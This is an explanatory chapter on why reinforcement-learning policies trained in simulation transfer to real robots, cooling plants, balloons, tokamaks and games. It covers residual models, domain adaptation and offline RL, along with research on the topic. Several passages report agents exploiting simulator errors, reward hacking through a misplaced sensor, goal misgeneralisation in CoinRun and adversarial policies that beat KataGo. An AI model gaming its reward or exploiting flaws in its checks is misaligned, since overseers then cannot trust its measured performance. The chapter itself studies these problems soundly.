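Varying a simulator's parameters may not help if one of its equations is wrong, such as one that models a motor as responding instantly. A real motor and its gears respond after a delay and have some slack, and the manufacturer's software imposes hidden limits on them.

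Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich addressed the gap between simulation and hardware in 2019 by learning a model of the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They recorded less than four minutes of leg movement and trained a network to predict each joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. They used this network in the simulator in place of the ideal motor model. A policy trained this way walked at 1.5 m/s on the real robot, 25% faster than the robot's previous record. A policy trained with the ideal motor model made the real legs shake violently.

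A network can learn how a single joint behaves from four minutes of data because a joint has few inputs. It is much harder to record enough data to model everything a robot might touch.

### Recognising the floor while walking

The robot on ice and rubber would not have to compromise if it could tell which surface it was on. Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a policy to adapt to its conditions in two stages. The first takes place in simulation, where the exact friction, payload and motor strength are available. One network compresses these values into a short code, and the policy learns to walk with the code as an extra input. In the second stage, another network learns to predict the code from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. The real robot uses this prediction because the true values are not available outside simulation.

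For example, if a leg moves further than expected from its command, the floor is probably slippery. The policy works with any code that leads to the right adjustment, so the robot doesn't have to identify the cause.

Kumar and colleagues tested their four-legged robot outdoors without further training. It walked down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although its training in simulation had included no stairs or sinking ground.

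A robot gets little information about the floor while standing still, and when it walks onto a new surface, the information comes late. At 2 m/s, it travels a metre before its last half second of data comes entirely from the new surface, and it may fall within that metre. The prediction is also reliable only for conditions like those in training.

### Corrections from real data

Instead of replacing part of the simulator, engineers can keep it and train a network to predict its mistakes. The corrected forecast is

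$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $g$ is the learned correction, usually called a residual model. Aljalbout and colleagues list uses that range from the air forces on a fast drone to the bending of a soft, air-powered arm. Since $g$ has to learn only what the physics leaves out, it usually needs less data than a simulator learned from scratch.

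Another version uses a learned model to correct the commands sent to the real robot. If a real joint moves 9 degrees when the simulated one moves 10, the model can change a 10-degree command to about 11.1 degrees. Engineers can add this correction after training without changing the policy.

Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich used residual models for Swift, a racing drone that flew against three human champions in 2022. They flew an early policy, recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time of the event. A pilot evenly matched with the champions would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the race results alone don't prove that Swift was better, but they show that a policy trained in simulation can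 compete at that level. Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Swift wasn't trained to keep flying after a crash, which human pilots can often do.

Residual models are reliable only near the data they were fitted to. A correction fitted to one policy's flights may be wrong for a faster policy, which could then learn to exploit the error during training, as can happen in any learned simulator. Collecting new recordings after each round of training reduces this risk.

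### Training on both kinds of data, and on the robot

Real and simulated data can also train the policy together. This is common when the policy learns by imitating demonstrations, and the objective is then a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{sim}}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{sim}}$ measure how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones in the real and simulated data. With 100 real demonstrations and 9,900 simulated ones, sampling uniformly at random would make only 1% of the training data real. Setting α = 0.5 makes each real demonstration count 99 times as much as a simulated one. This keeps the simulator's quirks from dominating training, but the policy may overfit the 100 real demonstrations.

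Aljalbout and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning method by Niu and colleagues that gives lower value to simulated actions whose results disagree with real recordings. This discourages the policy from relying on parts of the simulator known to be wrong.

The last step is often fine-tuning, in which the policy continues to learn on the robot itself. This can correct errors that nobody thought to model. But a million steps at 50 per second take more than five and a half hours of uninterrupted movement. Exploration can also damage the robot, so fine-tuning needs the cost limits or fallback policies described earlier. Simulation can shorten this stage by teaching the robot which movements will reveal most about its surroundings. A robot might learn to gauge an unfamiliar box's weight by nudging it before lifting it.

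### Humanoids and hands in 2026

Google DeepMind's recent robot models learn from a mixture of real and simulated data. They are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, results were mixed on the humanoid Apollo with many-fingered hands. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag, 40% with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. It did better on two arms with simple grippers, at 74% for general picking and placing and 90% for precise insertion.

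The next version, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model of this kind, came out in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gives success rates for some of its tasks in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), alongside those of an earlier baseline model:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
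| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large improvements, although a robot that folds trousers correctly two times in five still needs someone to watch it.

Google DeepMind's most widely reported figure is a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Apollo 2, a newer version of the humanoid, moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

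This result does not test transfer from simulation alone. 智东西 explains that Gemini 4 Argon built simulated copies of real scenes and generated thousands of practice runs in them, which the developers combined with real demonstrations. Apptronik, the robot's maker, also credits a few weeks of additional training. Its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, but this does not show how much of that performance came from simulated practice. Apptronik is still investing heavily in real data. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the site in Austin collects this data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind.

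The number of trials is also unknown. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how many there were, how long the test lasted or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the rate is almost certainly between 94% and 98%. Even a true success rate of 96% may not be enough for a factory. If that rate applies to each bracket separately and a container holds ten brackets, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake.

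### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

To simulate a walking robot, engineers mostly have to model its body, which they can measure once and simulate many times. The ground varies, but a few properties such as friction, slope and softness describe much of what matters about it. A robot that handles objects constantly has to handle new ones, whose shapes, weights and materials make them slip or bend differently. Cloth and plastic bags are especially hard to simulate because they have no fixed shape.

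Small errors also matter less in walking. If a foot lands two centimetres off target, the next step can correct for it. But a key two millimetres out of line with the lock doesn't go in, and pushing harder may knock it out of the gripper. The light bulb is probably another example, since the robot has to line up the threads before screwing it in, whereas they are already engaged when it starts unscrewing.

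Walking and handling objects also differ in what the robot needs to sense. Many walking policies need only joint angles and body motion, which simulators reproduce fairly well. Handling objects usually requires cameras, but the robot's fingers often hide the point of contact. Tactile sensors can help, but simulators tend to idealise them.

Walking can still be difficult. A robot also needs vision to choose footholds on broken ground, and a fall can do more damage to a heavy humanoid than to a small four-legged robot. Some handling tasks, however, are easier. Lifting rigid boxes from a table with a simple gripper involves few of these difficulties.

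### Can work on transfer get in the way of learning?

All of these methods take effort, and some of it may be counterproductive. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue this about large humanoids in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin. Their first complaint is an engineering problem they call simulator lock-in. Once a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot, switching to another means repeating much of the work, so the team's research becomes limited to what its simulator can do.

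They also complain that a realistic simulator can make exploration fail. In the usual set-up, the policy gives each joint a target angle, and a controller applies a torque equal to the joint's distance from the target times a number called the gain. An untrained policy explores by picking targets at random. This makes a light robot stutter, the stuttering turns into quick little steps, and the robot soon learns to walk.

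A heavy robot needs a much higher gain to hold itself up. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that the gain grows with mass times length. If every dimension of a robot is multiplied by $c$, its mass grows by $c^3$ and the gain by $c^4$. The strongest torque its motors can produce grows only by $c^3$, so

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{maximum torque}} \propto \frac{c^4}{c^3} = c$$

If a random target 10 degrees away takes 60% of the available torque on a small robot, it would take 120% on a robot twice the size. The larger robot's motor would hit its limit, and the robot would learn little from the attempt. Lowering the gain makes learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly because the real robot needs the high gain.

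Morgenstein and colleagues propose learning the movement first and dealing with the motors afterwards. They trained Apollo to walk in a simplified simulator with low gains, no delay, no joint friction and no torque limits. A second network learned to predict the pose that would follow each step. They then trained a new policy in a carefully validated simulator and rewarded it for matching the predicted poses. The new policy ran on the real robot without further training.

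Other research also suggests that the most accurate simulator isn't always the best for training. Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which a learned model that was accurate mainly where returns were high led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another case, tuning a simulator's parameters for control performance worked better than setting them to their most likely values.

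But the proposal only postpones the transfer work. The final policy still depends on a simulator that Apptronik worked hard to match to the robot, and the paper calls such work necessary. Movements learned without torque limits may also be impossible for the real motors. The second stage of training would then have to undo this form of simulator exploitation.

The scaling argument gives a reason to expect trouble but doesn't measure it. It also assumes a fixed gear ratio, while designers of large robots can choose gears that trade speed for torque. The paper offers a plausible diagnosis for heavy humanoids and a working example, but it doesn't show how much the two-stage method helps. It reports no hardware success rates or trial counts, and it doesn't compare the method with training directly in the validated simulator. Its statement that heavy domain randomisation has fallen out of practice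 also seems to conflict with Aljalbout and colleagues, who describe randomisation as one of the most widely used methods in robotics, though the two claims may refer to different robots.

### Measuring whether a policy has transferred

A simulated score can be far from the real one and still be useful, provided that it ranks policies correctly. Researchers measure this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between simulated and real success across several policies. Suppose a team tests three policies on a robot and in two simulators:

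| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 60% | 50% | 40% | |
| Simulator 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Simulator 2 | 50% | 45% | 55% | −0.5 |

Simulator 2's estimates are closer to the real results for every policy, but a team that relied on them would choose policy C, the worst of the three. The team would choose the best policy if it used Simulator 1, even though that simulator's estimates are 30 points too high.

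Abhishek Kadian and colleagues, who introduced this measure in 2020, found a correlation of only 0.18 for a popular navigation simulator. Agents had learned to slide along walls, which let them take shortcuts unavailable to a real robot. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including the sliding, the correlation rose to 0.84. The earlier simulation scores had partly measured how well each agent exploited the simulator. A high correlation can fall if new policies exploit another simulator error, so researchers need to measure it again as training continues.

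Simulated and real returns may not measure the same thing. A simulator can end an episode at the moment of a collision, while a real robot may have no sensor to detect one. The simulator can also put every object back in exactly the same place, which makes the starting positions easier than those the robot will face at work.

Real trials are the better evidence, but only with enough of them. A team needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one. Many robot experiments use far fewer. A video of a success shows only that the policy can succeed. A policy that works one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one successful video in ten attempts.

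A useful report of a robot trial says how many attempts were made, how the researchers chose the starting conditions, how often a person had to step in, and what happened in the failures. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. A robot that stops when it loses its grip on a part delays production by a few seconds, while one that keeps swinging its arm may hit somebody.

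## Transfer in resource management and games

A policy that runs a cooling plant or plays a video game can do worse in use than in training, even though it doesn't have to grip objects or keep its balance. The simulator is sometimes inaccurate, as it often is for robots. Training may also cover too few situations, or an opponent may search for the policy's weaknesses. These last two problems can cause failures even when the simulator is exact.

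### Slow plants and people who react

The result of a walking robot's step is clear within a second. A cooling plant whose settings are chosen every five minutes produces 288 examples a day, as many as a robot acting 50 times a second produces in about six seconds.

Conditions also change while the data comes in. Demand for cooling depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. Dirt and mineral deposits make the equipment less efficient until someone cleans it. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. A simulator fitted to data from spring may therefore be inaccurate by autumn.

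People may also react to the policy. Suppose a traffic-signal policy is trained in a simulator that replays a recording of last year's traffic, and it learns to give one road longer green lights. The queue on that road disappears in the simulator. In the city, drivers notice the faster route and switch to it, so the queue comes back. The recording was accurate, but it couldn't show how drivers would respond to signal timings that nobody had tried.

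Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, describe a similar effect in computing. A more efficient data centre makes computation cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. The net energy saving is then

$$\Delta E_{\text{net}} = E(\pi_0, \mu_0) - E(\pi, \mu_\varepsilon), \qquad \mu_\varepsilon = \mu_0\,(1 + \varepsilon\delta)$$

Here $E$ is energy use, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the old and new policies, $\mu_0$ is the original demand, δ is the fall in the cost of computation, and ε measures how strongly demand responds to that fall. Suppose a new policy cuts energy use from 100 units to 90 at the same demand and makes computation 4% cheaper. If ε is 1.5, demand rises by 6%, energy use goes back up to 95.4, and the saving is 4.6 units instead of 10. Ullah and colleagues found that none of the 28 studies of data-centre control they examined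 included this effect. They don't estimate ε themselves, so the real loss of savings could be much smaller or larger than in this example.

Operators can also refuse to follow the policy. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that the operators of large supercomputers will be reluctant to trust an optimiser they can't inspect. If they overrule it whenever it does something unusual, the plant runs on an untested mixture of the learned policy and their own decisions.

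### Cooling two commercial buildings

The best-documented field test of reinforcement learning in cooling did not use a simulator. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, a collaboration between DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The policy controlled plants that chill water and pump it through buildings. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and how many pumps to run.

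The researchers compared the policy with Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned beforehand. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the first site was a university campus and the second was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

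These percentages refer to the energy used by the chiller plant, not by the whole building. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, probably because there are fewer ways to run equipment that is near full capacity, so a test in midsummer might have shown smaller savings.

Without a simulator, the policy had to explore on the real plant. At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 possible settings, all within 59 fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted each setting's energy use and whether it would break any of 24 limits on sensor readings. The program added a safety margin where the networks disagreed, removed the risky settings and chose among the rest. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could switch back to its ordinary rules. The policy stayed within the sensor limits most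 of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did.

The hardest problem came from the training data. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so its records contained little information about the effects of other settings. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well from weather and demand without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing between settings. The researchers discovered this by checking the predictions against what engineers knew, such as that running two chillers instead of one wastes energy at low demand but saves it at high demand.

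They fixed the problem by selecting the networks' inputs more carefully and training only on data collected by the new policy, even though the old controller's records were about ten times as large. There was no simulator, so the failure came from narrow training data.

Setting the limits also took work, because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the policy with no permitted setting, so the researchers and Trane had to loosen them. Luo and colleagues conclude that no standard algorithm would have worked without major changes. Savings of 9% and 13% are good results against a tuned controller, but they came from two closely supervised tests, and each new building would need some of the same work.

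### Data centres

Data centres are an easier place to start because their demand for cooling is usually steadier. The best-known result is Google's 2016 report that neural-network recommendations had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. It is also unclear whether Google used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's cooling as a confirmed case, but Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to one that Google used in its data centres.

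*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on existing records instead of letting it explore.

Most such research uses only simulation. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues classified, 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. Ullah and colleagues also cite evidence that simplified assumptions about demand inflate simulated savings, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

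When thousands of processors in a data centre train one AI model, they start and stop work together, and the resulting swings in power can threaten grid equipment. Ullah and colleagues note that a data centre's own simulation models may omit these swings. A policy trained on such a model would suffer from its inaccuracy.

Even with a correct grid model, an agent can cause problems if its reward is wrong. Operators can delay flexible computing jobs until electricity is cheaper or cleaner, but the cheapest hours are not always the cleanest. Ullah and colleagues cite a study in which this flexibility lowered the cost of running a grid with little renewable power but raised its emissions. An agent rewarded for lowering cost could therefore raise emissions even if its designers wanted to reduce them.

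### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could control only its altitude, so it steered by moving to a height where the wind blew the right way. It could measure the wind only along its path, and weather forecasts for other places were sometimes wrong.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a policy to control balloons, using tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. They compared it with StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had refined over many years. In a first test over Peru in July 2019, a balloon flown by the new policy stayed closer to the target than a nearby balloon flown by StationSeeker.

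The main test lasted 39 days over the Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker was known to work very well. The new policy flew for nearly 3,000 hours, equivalent to about three balloons flying continuously. It kept the balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to move quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the new policy drifted more slowly within the permitted area. A separate safety layer checked the policy's commands.

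Loon then used the policy in normal operations until the company closed in 2021. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, doesn't give the size of either improvement. Still, a 39-day comparison with a strong baseline is better evidence than most robot trials provide.

The task also suited simulation because a balloon is too small to change the wind, so the simulator didn't have to predict how the weather would respond to the policy. The policy also had plenty of time to correct small errors, since balloons drift slowly and Loon's usually stayed up for hundreds of days.

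### Plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak's controller has to adjust 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold the plasma in place, and an error can end the experiment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and ran them on a real tokamak in Switzerland without further training. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once.

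In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy. In a basic test lasting about a second, the researchers wanted to keep the plasma's electric current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and its edge within 2 centimetres. The policy's root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Other policies produced more unusual plasmas, including two separate plasmas in the same vessel for a fifth of a second.

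Several precautions helped the policies to transfer. The researchers measured the delays and noise of the real equipment and added them to the simulator. They also used domain randomisation, varying the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance within ranges taken from past experiments.

The simulator was also unreliable in certain known conditions. Whenever a policy entered one of these during training, the simulation ended with a large penalty. Policies therefore couldn't gain reward from the simulator's errors in those conditions, but the penalty doesn't protect against unknown errors.

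The real power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current reversed. The researchers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to avoid the problem by applying more voltage during the reversal.

Degrave and colleagues say the main advantage of a learned policy over conventional controllers is less design work, since a new plasma shape mostly needs a new reward instead of a new set of controllers. The experiments show that a policy can transfer to a fast and unstable machine if the machine's physics is well understood. They are weaker evidence about long-term use because each run was short.

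### The coin at the end of the level

A video game usually has no reality gap, because the agent is trained and tested in the same program. But the program can generate far more levels than the agent sees in training. If the training levels vary too little, the agent may memorise a sequence of moves that fails on other levels. Researchers therefore train agents on many generated levels and test them on new ones.

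All the training levels may share a feature that lets an agent earn the reward while pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and gaps. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, since the reward was correct throughout.

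"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor the first, and training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

A success rate can hide this failure because an agent may touch the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline for hitting it by chance was 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

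When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin around within the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun*, another agent learned to seek the coin after further, unrewarded training on levels where the coin had been moved.

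The amount of variety needed depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another of their games, agents opened chests with keys and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time. These failures all come from narrow training, and a more accurate simulator would not fix them.

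Sometimes the right generalisation is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the agent could not have learned from its training.

### Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

The rules of Go are short and exact, and Go programs have been far better than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, by training an adversary in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could predict KataGo's replies by querying its neural network, but it learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

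The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, after which that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

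Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and each one it follows is called a visit. It needs only a small number of visits to play better than any human. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

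KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Wang and colleagues' adversary then lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network type. They then trained adversaries against each defence.

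| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Offering KataGo a bad exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
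| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games once its opponent used 4,096 visits. But the two defences that trained KataGo on attacks worked much better against those attacks than against new ones, even though people can hardly tell some of the ring attacks apart.

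Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, the program gets little practice in defending one. If so, the underlying fault is narrow training. Average results against ordinary opponents don't reveal the weakness because it rarely matters in those games, but the adversary exploits it to win most of the time.

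They also found that defending against any one attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so faster ways to find attacks might eventually produce a robust program. For now, designers can't assume that a policy is hard to exploit just because it plays far better than people.

### Playing Atari with a real joystick

In the usual Atari benchmark, the game pauses while the agent chooses an action. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a version that keeps running. A camera films a small screen, and a robot moves an ordinary Atari joystick. The agent also gets its reward through the camera, from coded markers beside the game.

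About 165 milliseconds pass between an image appearing and the joystick responding, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to a human reaction time and lasts about ten frames at the game's 60 frames a second. An agent can learn to allow for it, for example by moving its paddle to where the ball will be.

The agents learned directly on the robot, without a simulator of the joystick or camera. They improved at all six games in five and a half hours of play each, so neither the delay nor the camera prevented learning. Javed and colleagues did not measure how many points the agents lost because of the delay, or try policies trained in the ordinary emulator.

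To test the effect of slight hardware changes, the researchers trained policies on one robot for six hours and then ran them on a second robot and joystick built to the same design. Scores were lower in all six games, especially in those that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

The policy had trained on only one robot and had adapted to that robot's exact timing. The problem did not come from a simulator or from the second robot being a worse machine. When the researchers let the agents keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, the agents' scores improved.

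The robot could keep learning because a missed ball does no damage. However, its early, jerky movements wore out the joystick, so the researchers made them smoother. They also added an automatic rule that briefly releases a motor when it draws too much current, whatever action the agent has chosen. With these changes, the robot ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

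## How the three problems are connected

Reward hacking, simulator exploitation and unsafe exploration can all damage the same machine, and avoiding one can cause another. An invented example with only three actions shows this.

### Three ways to overheat a server rack

Every hour, an agent sets the cooling of a server room to high, medium or low. At low cooling, hot exhaust air flows back into one rack, which overheats and suffers damage worth 200 units of electricity per hour.

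| Cooling | Electricity per hour | Damage per hour | True cost | Cost if nobody notices the hot rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Low | 60 | 200 | 260 | 60 |

Suppose first that the agent learns in the real server room, but a technician has put the temperature sensor where it misses the hot rack. The reward subtracts electricity and any damage the sensor detects, so the penalty for low cooling seems to be 60. The agent chooses low cooling, which is reward hacking.

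Now suppose that the sensor works, but the agent trains in a simulator that leaves out the hot air flowing back. The reward would correctly penalise overheating, but nothing overheats in the simulator. Low cooling again seems to cost 60, so the agent again chooses it, which is an example of simulator exploitation.

Finally, suppose the sensor works and there is no simulator, so the agent has to try the settings on real servers. Ten trial hours at low cooling cost 2,600 units, which is 1,800 more than ten hours at medium. The agent then correctly settles on medium. Medium saves 20 units an hour compared with high, so it takes 90 hours to recover the 1,800. If the damage is unacceptable, the trial is unsafe exploration, even though the agent ends up with the best policy.

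The operator would discover the simulator's error in the first real hour, when the measured cost is 260 instead of 60. The misplaced sensor's readings would keep matching the agent's predictions, so the operator would discover that error only after somebody found the damaged servers.

### Avoiding one danger brings in another

Training in a simulator avoids the ten costly hours, but the simulator may leave out the hot air. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes this trade-off across several fields. Meta accepted it in its data centres because, as *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains, a policy learned on the live system could breach service requirements or let equipment overheat.

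Engineers can correct a simulator with data from the real machine, but collecting that data means going back to real trials. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle, using a simulator learned from 16.5 hours of recorded movement. The policy found errors in the simulator. In one simulated run, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, an invisible force pulled the box towards a distant hand.

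The researchers ran these policies on the real robot and trained the simulator on the results. They did this seven times, which added 4.4 hours of data. The final policy lifted the box in eight of ten attempts on the real robot.

Reaching for a box the wrong way does little harm. In the server room, the same method would mean running the cooling on low until the simulator had learned to model the hot air. If that took ten hours, the loss would be 1,800 units, the same as when learning without a simulator.

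Some simulator errors don't need such a repair. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some robot policies partly degenerated into nonsensical actions that earned rewards only in a learned simulator. It concludes that training in a flawed simulator can still improve real performance, as long as the errors don't dominate the changes that matter on the real robot.

### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning avoids both simulators and new trials by learning from existing records. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and a data centre may already have years of these records.

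But records contain little information about actions that nobody took. Suppose the old controller used only high and medium cooling. A model that fits a straight line to the recorded costs of 100 and 80 predicts 60 for low cooling, so the agent chooses low again. The records would include the damage from low cooling only if somebody had already run it and caused that damage. They also contain any errors made by the sensor that produced them.

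Q-learning makes the problem worse. Its target takes the reward and next state from the records, but then uses the highest value estimate among all possible next actions, including unrecorded ones. Choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse, and *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that errors can be much larger for actions that are rare in the data.

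For example, suppose three actions are equally good and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate is then 0.75 too high on average. If one action is missing from the records and its estimate is instead 10 too high or 10 too low, the average overestimate rises to 5.25. The inflated value then enters the target for the previous state. As *SMAC* (2026) explains, this can reinforce the policy's preference for a bad action.

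Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They trained agents offline on three sets of records:

- a million steps from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, to cover many situations
- the experience of another agent while it was learning, with both agents training on the same data at the same time
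- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task

All the offline agents did much worse than the agents that had collected the data, and their value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and the only important difference was that one of them chose the actions. The offline agent still did worse in every trial. Training on expert records didn't help either, because the agent overestimated the value of actions the expert had never taken and soon preferred them.

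An agent that can act corrects such mistakes by exploring. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. An offline agent never gets that result. Exploration can therefore cause harm, but it also corrects overestimation. The learned simulators in the legged-robot audit had a similar gap in their data because their training recording contained no falls.

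*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the usual remedy as keeping the policy close to actions that the data support. Fujimoto and colleagues let their agent choose only among actions similar to those in the data. They prove that, in a finite environment without randomness, such a policy does at least as well from any state in the data as the policy that produced the data.

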